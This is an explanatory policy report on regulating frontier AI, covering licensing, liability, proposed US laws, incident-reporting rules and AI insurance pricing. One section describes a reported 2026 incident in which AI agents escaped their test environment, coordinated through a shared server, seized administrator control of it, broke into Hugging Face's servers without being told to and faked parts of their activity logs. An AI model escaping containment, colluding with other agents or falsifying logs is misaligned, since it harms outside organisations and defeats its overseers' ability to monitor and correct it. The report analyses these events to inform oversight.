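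The risk also may not be proportional to the number of users, since a terrorist needs only one account and a spy needs to steal only one copy. For those dangers, choosing the first customers carefully matters more than limiting their number. A developer can shut a model down after a bad trial if it has kept the model on its own computers, but not if it has published the model for anyone to download, so publication should come last, if at all.

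### Using a licence and liability together

A regulator can rely on both a licence and lawsuits. Shavell shows in his 1983 model that using both is usually better than using either alone, unless injurers would always pay in full or would pay so little that liability hardly affects them. In his example, the best standard under regulation alone requires parties to spend $86.12 on care. If they also face liability, have $80,000 in assets and expect victims to sue 90% of the time, the best standard falls to $70. It then affects only parties that would do less than about $13,000 of harm, because the others already spend more than $70 for fear of lawsuits.

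The lower standard is better because it spares the least dangerous parties some unnecessary spending, while liability keeps the more dangerous ones careful. As liability gets weaker, the best standard rises. If parties have $70,000 in assets and face a 65% chance of suit, the best standard is $76. If they have $60,000 and face a 50% chance, it is $86.12 again, and liability adds nothing.

In Shavell's extended model, only the regulator knows the size of one part of the harm. The parties expect that part to be $10,000, but it could be zero or $20,000. With the same $80,000 in assets and 90% chance of suit, the standard should be $81 if the regulator knows that this part is $20,000. If the regulator knows that it is zero, no standard is needed, because the parties are already worried enough. A government institute that tests models from several companies might have this kind of extra knowledge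 if it found a danger that one company had missed.

In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson found another reason to combine liability with safety regulation. They studied firms that don't know how much care a court will require under negligence. If courts are unpredictable enough, a firm may take too little care and hope for a lenient judge. A minimum safety standard prevents this. The standard can be lower than it would need to be without liability, because the fear of damages still makes firms exceed it.

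Both arguments support relying on liability for AI harms of a few billion dollars, which a large developer could pay for, and on mandatory precautions for harms that would bankrupt it. They also support leaving a licensed developer open to lawsuits. According to Shavell, this is the general principle in American law. The Supreme Court applied it to a medicine in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), ruling that a patient could sue over an inadequate warning even though the FDA had approved the label. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it ruled that federal law barred most such claims over medical devices that had gone through the FDA's full approval process.

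California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have treated AI models more like the devices. Private organisations approved by the state's attorney general would have certified models, giving developers a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage. A developer with a certificate would have had less reason to do more than the certifier asked. Certification was voluntary, so a certifier could have withheld the legal defence but could not have stopped a release. A second California bill from 2025, AB 1405, would have made AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on independence. It would have given developers no protection from lawsuits and auditors no power to block a model.

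### An approval process for AI models

Salvador proposes a licence for frontier models based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. To get it, the developer would have to describe the model, forecast how the model's abilities would grow and show that its security measures worked. During training, the regulator would write requirements for the model, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one to show that the model met it. The regulator would then check the results and issue a document setting out where and how the developer could deploy the model.

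Starting before training has an advantage over a check just before release, because a thief could steal an unreleased model or the developer could misuse it internally. Salvador admits that a developer might still secretly use a model without approval. The computing threshold might also miss a dangerous model or catch many harmless ones. The hardest problem is probably writing requirements that are specific enough to test and complete enough to make a model safe.

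The FAA's record shows that approval can work well and can also fail. Salvador points out that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. But the agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. During development, Boeing had made a flight-control program more powerful without fully explaining the change to the FAA, which had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff. An AI regulator would depend at least as heavily on developers for information.

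Weil objects that nobody knows which rules would make highly capable AI systems safe, so a regulator that prescribed precautions could only guess. AI researchers know much less about why a model misbehaves than aircraft engineers know about why wings break.

One answer is to delay writing most of the detailed rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that lawmakers start mostly with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and have regulators and outside experts watch closely how developers apply them. The regulator would add specific rules as people learned what worked. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that a regulator can judge a company's practices better than it can write detailed rules. If the second assumption is wrong, they think more detailed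 rules might be preferable.

A developer could submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made offshore oil operators write safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer might argue for an AI system. The simplest argument is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. If it is able to, the developer has to argue that safeguards would prevent one or that the model can be relied on not to cause one.

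The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but developers can rely on it less as models improve. For example, the Astra models succeeded against AISI's simulated network, so it would be hard to argue that they are incapable of a cyberattack. The other arguments depend on how often safeguards fail and how a model behaves when nobody is testing it, and evaluators find these hardest to measure.

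Companies can also write a safety case without learning anything from it. A British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and missed the danger that destroyed it. A regulator would need experts of its own to find the weakest step in a developer's argument.

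Safety cases answer Weil's claim that a licence requires officials to know the right precautions in advance, but they don't produce a reliable value of *p*. Experts would still sometimes disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, and the regulator would then have to refuse the licence or accept the risk.

### Who could stop a model in December 2026?

No government in Europe or the United States requires a general licence for a frontier model. The European Commission has the clearest power to intervene. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can require risk reduction if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but the Act does not specify how probable the harm must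 be for a concern to count as serious. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual outside audits, which are weaker than a licence because a company could release a model in January and not hear the auditor's criticisms until December.

The federal government has mostly asked for cooperation. *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that asks companies to submit frontier models for review 30 days before a full release. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary,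 so it gives neither the government nor an auditor legal power to stop a release.

The US government used export controls to stop two of Anthropic's models. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*, access ended on 12 June and resumed on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions. Export law lets officials restrict a technology on national security grounds without showing a court that it would probably cause a catastrophe. Congress also exempted these decisions from most of the ordinary rules that let companies challenge an agency in court.

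Several bills would create a regulatory power specifically for AI. The comparison below draws on Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) and the text of a 2025 Senate bill on congress.wiki.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
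|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
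| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | A qualifying incident that happened outside structured testing |
| Senate bill of 2025 | Nobody would need to, since deployment would be illegal | The developer had not met the bill's duties, such as giving the government information about the model |

The 2025 bill comes closest to a licence, and a developer that violated it would pay at least $1 million a day. The AI Kill Switch Act lets the government act only after something has gone wrong. Even July's break-in at Hugging Face might not have allowed it to act, because the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

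The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed private verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This is the same comparison as $5 billion against *p* × $1 trillion, so the verifier would also have to choose between a *p* of 0.01% and one of 5%.

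To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find that the catastrophic risk was "present or impending". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. A model with a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe sometime in the next ten years would clearly fail the verifier's test, because its expected loss would be $20 billion, but the Secretary might not be able to show that the catastrophe was impending.

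*The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) would make verifiers almost immune from lawsuits. Someone injured in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. No auditing firm could pay for a $1 trillion disaster anyway, and few might take the work without some protection. But a verifier paid by the developer would have little to fear from the courts if it carelessly approved a dangerous model. The bill relies on government licensing to keep verifiers honest, and would have Congress's auditors report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

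Anthropic's draft has nearly the same threshold, but the government would have to persuade a judge before acting. That step could delay an emergency response by days. It would also protect developers from officials who act on weak evidence or for political reasons. The government could act only on dangers from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

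Neither bill says how probable the catastrophe has to be. The FRONTIER Act requires a "foreseeable, material risk", and a judge could reasonably regard a 5% chance of mass death as material and a 0.01% chance as too small. In the opening example, the government would probably win only if it persuaded the court to believe the pessimist. Both bills leave the burden of proof with the government, whereas the FDA can keep a drug off the market until its maker shows that it is safe.

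Both would also limit powers the government already has. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would bar every other department and agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that rule after what happened in June, but a rule that requires evidence and a hearing is also easier to defend than an improvised use of export controls.

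Senators have considered putting more of the burden on developers by letting the Commerce Secretary ask them for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. In a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of campaign groups objected to overriding state laws and asked for safety standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits and the freedom for states to go further.

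By the end of September, the AI safety talks between Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying that the committee could take up a bill only after the November election.

The Democrats' victory in that election has changed the FRONTIER Act's prospects and probably its contents. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is rewriting the bill so that states could keep stricter laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte. They report that the Democrats will have 56 seats in the next Senate and at least 259 in the House. The party would still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican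 representatives.

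## What should be reported before anyone is hurt?

An official who wants to stop a dangerous model needs evidence, and most of it is in the developer's logs. A law can require developers to hand some of it over. Its drafters must decide which events count, how soon a report is due, who receives it, who else may read it, and whether the state can still punish a company for a mistake it has reported. They must also decide whether companies have to report how much activity passed without incident, since a count of incidents is hard to interpret without that figure.

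A plane crash in 1974 shows why a duty to report only accidents starts too late. That autumn, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, and all 92 people on board died.

### Aviation, nuclear power and medicines

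After the crash, the FAA invited pilots to report near misses, but many didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports. NASA's analysts may phone a pilot for details, and they remove anything that could identify the pilot before they publish a report.

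The FAA may not use a report to NASA as evidence against the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA also waives the fine or suspension for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has no other recent violations, though the violation can still go on the pilot's record. A pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude therefore has a good reason to report it, even if nobody else seems to have noticed.

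The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long required nuclear plants to telephone it within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of various less serious events. A plant then has 60 days to send a written report, which gives its engineers time to find the cause. The rules describe reportable events in technical detail. For instance, a plant must report a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if the plant never needed the system.

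The public can read these reports, and the NRC can still fine a plant's owner for what went wrong, though it may reduce the fine if the owner found and fixed the problem itself. Owners report anyway, partly because NRC inspectors work at the plant every day and a serious event would be hard to hide from them.

Drug companies must tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days of learning of it, whether or not they think the drug caused it. But they usually hear about reactions from doctors and patients, who generally don't have to report them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), a review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir of 37 studies from 12 countries, found that 94% of reactions went unreported in the median study.

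Frontier developers are more like nuclear plants than doctors, because there are only a few of them and they can automatically record what their agents do. But no government inspector works in their offices, and nobody has yet written a list of reportable technical events as precise as the NRC's.

### From a count to a rate

Suppose the FDA receives 60 reports that a drug has damaged someone's liver. If doctors report 6% of such cases, there were 1,000 cases. In the middle half of the studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, so the true number could easily be from about 330 to 3,000. If a newspaper story then led doctors to report 12% of cases, the number of reports would double even if the drug harmed no more people than before.

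To calculate a rate, a regulator also needs to know the *exposure*, the number of opportunities for the event to happen, such as prescriptions or flights. The NRC knows how long each reactor ran, so it can tell whether the rate of written reports is rising. It gets 100 to 200 of these reports a year from fewer than 100 reactors, or one or two per reactor. It can also estimate how close each event came to a meltdown.

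NASA can't calculate a rate from the reports pilots send it because it doesn't know how many pilots had a near miss and didn't report it. So in the early 2000s it telephoned roughly 24,000 pilots and asked how many hours they had flown recently and how often certain things had gone wrong. NASA then refused to release the answers, saying that they could damage public confidence in the airlines, and relented only after Congress protested. A National Research Council panel later found flaws in the survey that made its rates unreliable. A regulator that collects the data needed to calculate a rate may therefore still get an unreliable one, or may not want to publish it.

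Anthropic told a California State Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026 that it had searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests and found three cases in which a model got into a real organisation's systems, according to the transcript published by CalMatters (2026). That is a rate of 1 in 47,000, but the models could do this only in tests that somebody had mistakenly left connected to the internet. If there were 300 such tests, for example, the relevant rate would be 1 in 100.

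### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face, a website where researchers share AI models and data, followed two months of near misses at OpenAI. In a technical report published in late August, OpenAI traces them back to 8 May, when an agent in a training run needed files it couldn't reach without internet access. It tried to break out through the server that supplied its software, and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the same server asking for a file it needed. Other agents found the notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

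By 26 May, agents had used the server to get onto the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access, but the training and testing continued.

On 26 June, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff on call traced it to the test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop. The agents kept the server so busy that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI then found out how much control the agents had, took the server offline and reported the flaw to the company that makes the server's software. It resumed the tests on 7 July.

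The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and they found login credentials that some of its users had accidentally left in public. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. About 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 joined the attack, which nobody had told the agents to carry out.

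Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI's staff to investigate the test again. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken those credentials. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

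The first accounts of the incident were incomplete. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, later corrected parts of it, and on 30 July corrected what it had said about other organisations' involvement. Mistakes like these are a reason to ask for a short report early and a full one later, as the NRC does, rather than wait for certainty.

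OpenAI took longer to disclose the near misses. Its employees told a security conference on 5 August that the events had begun in early May (Forlini, 2026), and OpenAI published the full sequence in the technical report three weeks later. It acknowledges in the report that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Anthropic's representative told the Assembly that the company had searched its own records because OpenAI had published what happened. If OpenAI had published its May or June findings too, Anthropic could have started looking weeks earlier.

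### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its agents had behaved. It limited the study to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Fortune (2026) gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes May, when the agents first got onto the internet.

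The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive the security failures were, or how effectively the company had investigated and repaired them. Their 91-page analysis could explain how the agents cooperated, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped the test in June, which is what a regulator would most want to know. OpenAI's own report gives many of the relevant dates and decisions, but OpenAI chose what to include.

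The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand an airline's records, question its staff and decide how far back to look without the airline's permission. METR and Redwood had only the access OpenAI was willing to give, and if they had refused its conditions, the public might have had no outside analysis.

### Why California's reporting law did not apply

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists four kinds of incident in its analysis of the bill:

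- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The break-in injured nobody, and nothing suggests that it did damage on that scale. The first three items therefore do not apply, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents for several days.

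The fourth item is the only one that covers near misses, and it is harder to rule out than the others. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. The item excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The state would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the act gives no figure for how large an increase is material.

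Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency services office, told the August hearing that the incident had not met the threshold. He acknowledged that the state knew about it only because OpenAI had chosen to disclose it. When Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether any reports had come through the state's portal, Snow said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to share information.

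A spokesperson for the office defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow said his office was reviewing the thresholds and would work with legislators if any needed changing. Governor Gavin Newsom's spokesperson said SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve.

Bauer-Kahan said the act left "gaping holes" in what the state could find out. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, said OpenAI seemed to have carried on as usual despite the warnings,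 and that nobody outside the company knew exactly what it had known and when.

The office is right that it doesn't need to hear about every stolen password at an AI company. But a legislature could avoid such reports without waiting for an injury, by requiring a report only when a developer's model enters another organisation's systems without permission or takes administrator control of the developer's own. Few ordinary cybersecurity incidents would fit that description, but the events of late June would. A rule covering only other organisations' systems would have missed them, because at that point the agents had taken over only OpenAI's server.

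The legislature had considered a broader rule. The committee's list of changes made to meet opponents' concerns includes limiting some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm, and dropping independent audits. The broader definition and the audits would both have given the state more information about events like those in June.

### Deadlines in California, New York and Europe

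New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It was amended to follow California's law closely, but kept a shorter reporting deadline. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines in days.

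| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | The four kinds of incident above | Nearly the same list | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
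| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It also calls for updates while the problem continues and a final report afterwards.

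If all three deadlines had applied to OpenAI's alarm of 27 June, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Europe's five days for a cybersecurity breach would have ended on 2 July, and California's 15 days on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. The shorter deadlines would have helped only if an official had understood the report better than OpenAI's staff understood the alarm. But none of the deadlines would have started without a reporting trigger that covers near misses.

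A deadline also needs a clear starting point. A team at OpenAI saw the message board in May, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't grasp its significance in early July. If a deadline starts only when senior managers understand what has happened, a company with poor internal communication gets more time, but if it starts when any employee sees something odd, the company may send hundreds of unchecked reports. The NRC partly avoids this problem by listing specific events, which the staff on duty can recognise without judging their importance.

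Another gap in Europe's rules is that the AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the rules may not reach the internal research model that carried out most of the breach, because OpenAI never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell, also took part, but with its usual safeguards reduced. A reporting duty that begins at release misses the period when developers test new models with their safeguards off.

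SB 53 covers unreleased models and requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. These summaries contain the developer's assessment of the risk and are due every three months by default, so they are no substitute for a prompt report of an event.

The law also has to say who else learns about an incident. SB 53's reporting section, as published by CounselStack, lets the state pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It doesn't mention foreign governments, or require a developer to warn the organisation whose systems its model entered. AI agents on the internet can easily cross borders. Australia, for example, learned late about an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. If developers had to notify victims directly, victims would find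 out sooner than they would through a confidential report to an office in California.

Other developers and the public will get even less. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, and the emergency services office will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027. Some secrecy is sensible, since a report might describe an unfixed flaw. But an annual total would not have given Anthropic a reason to check its records. NASA's system is better in this respect because it removes the names and publishes what happened.

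OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring would help a developer notice an incident, but the state would learn of it only if the law also required the developer to report it.

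By early October, Newsom had signed an executive order on AI oversight and two bills to strengthen safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, Ziosi et al. (2026) write that California still needs, among other things, to get enough information about serious incidents to the government.

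### When does it pay a developer to report?

A legal duty to report works only if companies obey it when nobody is watching. Let *R* be what reporting an incident would cost a developer, including bad publicity and any lawsuits that follow. Let *q* be the chance that somebody discovers the incident if the developer hides it, and *S* the penalty for hiding it. A developer that cares only about money will report if

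*R* < *q* × *S*

If *R* is $5 million and *q* is 10%, *S* must be more than $50 million. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million, so the developer would face an expected fine of $100,000 for avoiding a cost of $5 million.

The formula slightly overstates the necessary penalty, because a developer caught hiding an incident will usually face the publicity and lawsuits as well as the fine. Hiding the incident then costs the developer *q* × (*R* + *S*) on average, and the necessary penalty falls to $45 million. With a penalty of $1 million, the developer would report only if it thought discovery was more than 83% likely.

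OpenAI's behaviour fits this pattern, though it may have had other reasons. By 20 July, Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's server in its own investigation, so discovery was almost certain, and OpenAI disclosed its role within a day. Outsiders had little chance of noticing the message board in May or the takeover of the server in June, and OpenAI revealed those only after the break-in was public. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident from May, a takeover of a German website by agents, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

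A legislature can make hiding an incident less attractive by raising the penalty. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum penalty of $10 million, which would have made reporting worthwhile once discovery was more than 33% likely. Under Europe's much higher limit, a developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million, which would make reporting worthwhile even if the chance of discovery were 1%.

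American nuclear regulation shows that large penalties for concealment are possible. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. In 2006, the plant's owner agreed to pay $28 million after prosecutors accused it of misleading the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about its earlier inspections.

Protecting whistleblowers can also make discovery more likely. SB 53 protects employees who handle serious safety risks if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Unlike an outside inspector, an employee who had watched agents exchange messages in May would know where to look. But legislators removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed, and contractors do some of the testing at AI companies. For example, the tests in which Anthropic's models entered real systems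 involved an outside partner.

The remaining option is to lower the penalty for violations that companies report themselves. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that the state can do this without making companies much less careful. Suppose the penalty for a hidden violation is $100 million and the chance of discovery is 10%. Hiding the violation costs a company $10 million on average. If the state charges $9 million for a self-reported violation, the company will prefer to report, and it still has nearly as much reason to avoid the violation. With a $1 million penalty under SB 53, the same chance of discovery makes the average cost of hiding a violation only $100,000, which leaves almost no room for such a discount.

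### Reports as evidence in court

Lawsuits may worry a developer more than fines. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his claim that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had been escaping from their test environment. OpenAI had described such signs in August. Bonta also called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents", but it is hard to judge OpenAI's safety from that count without knowing how many tests were run.

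California argues that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A detailed account of earlier near misses is the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove that. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Whatever the merits of the case, a lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would have faced less legal risk if it had published less.

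Bonta, however, had already issued a subpoena, so he didn't depend on what OpenAI chose to publish. A court can usually order a company to produce its logs and internal messages, so a plaintiff who knew what to ask for could still get the facts if a report were kept out of court. The plaintiff would mainly lose the company's own summary of its mistakes.

American aviation law similarly bars anyone from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit over a crash, but victims can still use the flight recorder's data and question the mechanics. An AI law could likewise keep a developer's near-miss report out of court while leaving the developer's logs available as evidence. Most near misses have no victims, so this protection would rarely deprive anyone of compensation.

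Protection from penalties needs limits too, or a company might take risks deliberately and report them afterwards. The FAA's limits would suit AI fairly well. A developer could avoid a fine for an accidental failure it reported promptly, but not for one it had planned, hidden or allowed to happen repeatedly. OpenAI could have relied on such a rule on 27 June. It would have had a weaker claim to leniency by 7 July, when it resumed the tests after a second alarm.

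SB 53's reporting section keeps developers' reports confidential from journalists who file public records requests, but it does not bar the attorney general from using those reports in court.

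## Can insurers price and police a risk with no loss record?

California's emergency services office has to wait for a developer to report an incident. An insurer could refuse to sell a developer a policy unless it was allowed to read the developer's logs, and it would have good reason to read them carefully because it would have to pay for an accident. Insurers already supervise fire safety and nuclear plants in roughly this way. But they usually set premiums and choose which precautions to require by studying thousands of past claims, and nobody has yet made a claim for an AI catastrophe.

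### How an insurer builds a premium

An insurer charges for the expected loss, for expenses such as salaries and brokers' commissions, and for capital. An accident could happen in the first month, so the insurer must keep money in reserve to pay for it, and the investors who supply this money want a higher return than safe bonds pay. If nobody can give the insurer a reliable probability of an accident, it may add a charge for ambiguity.

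Suppose a policy pays $100 million if a developer's model causes a large accident during the year. The insurer has many unrelated policies, so it doesn't need to hold the whole $100 million in reserve. It holds $40 million if it knows the probability of an accident is 0.1%, and $60 million if it knows the probability is 1%. Its investors want 8% a year more than bonds pay.

| Part of the premium | Probability is 0.1% | Probability is 1% | One expert says 0.1%, another 1% |
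|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $0.10 million | $1.00 million | $0.55 million |
| Expenses | $0.50 million | $0.50 million | $0.50 million |
| Capital | $3.20 million | $4.80 million | $4.00 million |
| Ambiguity | None | None | $0.80 million |
| Total | $3.80 million | $6.30 million | $5.85 million |

In the last column, the insurer gives both experts equal weight and uses the average, 0.55%. If it were sure of that figure, it would keep $50 million in reserve. Because the pessimist may be right, it keeps $60 million, and the extra $10 million costs $800,000 a year.

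When the probability rises tenfold, the premium rises by only about two-thirds. At a probability of 0.1%, the expected loss makes up less than 3% of the premium, and most of the rest pays for capital. A customer therefore can't tell from the premium alone how likely the insurer thinks an accident is.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that cyber-insurance usually costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the policy's *limit*, the most the insurer will pay. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge about 6% to 10% of the limit to cover AI catastrophes, even when the limit is only a few hundred million dollars. An insurer that charges 8% doesn't necessarily believe there is an 8% chance of a catastrophe. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI systems, though he states that it did not finance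 his research.

People have nevertheless tried to infer probabilities from premiums. A 1981 study concluded that nuclear insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, a rate fifty times Rasmussen's estimate. Trout cites a later government study as evidence that the insurers were more accurate, but that depends on which events are counted. Judged by the five meltdowns, the insurers' figure was ten times too high, while Rasmussen's was only five times too low. The near misses at Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco fit the insurers' figure much better. Part of the premium may also have been a charge for capital or ambiguity, in which case the insurers expected accidents less often than once in 400 reactor-years.

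### Do insurers charge more when experts disagree?

*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) surveyed three groups who help set premiums. Actuaries recommend a price from past losses, underwriters decide whether to sell the policy and for how much, and reinsurers sell insurance to insurers. All three groups wanted to charge more when the probability of a loss was ambiguous, and some respondents said they would rather not sell such policies at all.

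In an earlier survey, one actuary priced a $100,000 loss with a probability of 35%. When experts agreed on the 35%, the actuary asked for the expected loss, $35,000. When the experts disagreed but 35% was still the best estimate, the actuary multiplied the expected loss by 1.25, wrote "Conf factor" beside the calculation and asked for $43,750.

These extra charges can compound, because an underwriter may not realise that the actuary has already added one. If the actuary, the underwriter and the reinsurer each added 25%, the price would almost double, although each would think their own increase was moderate.

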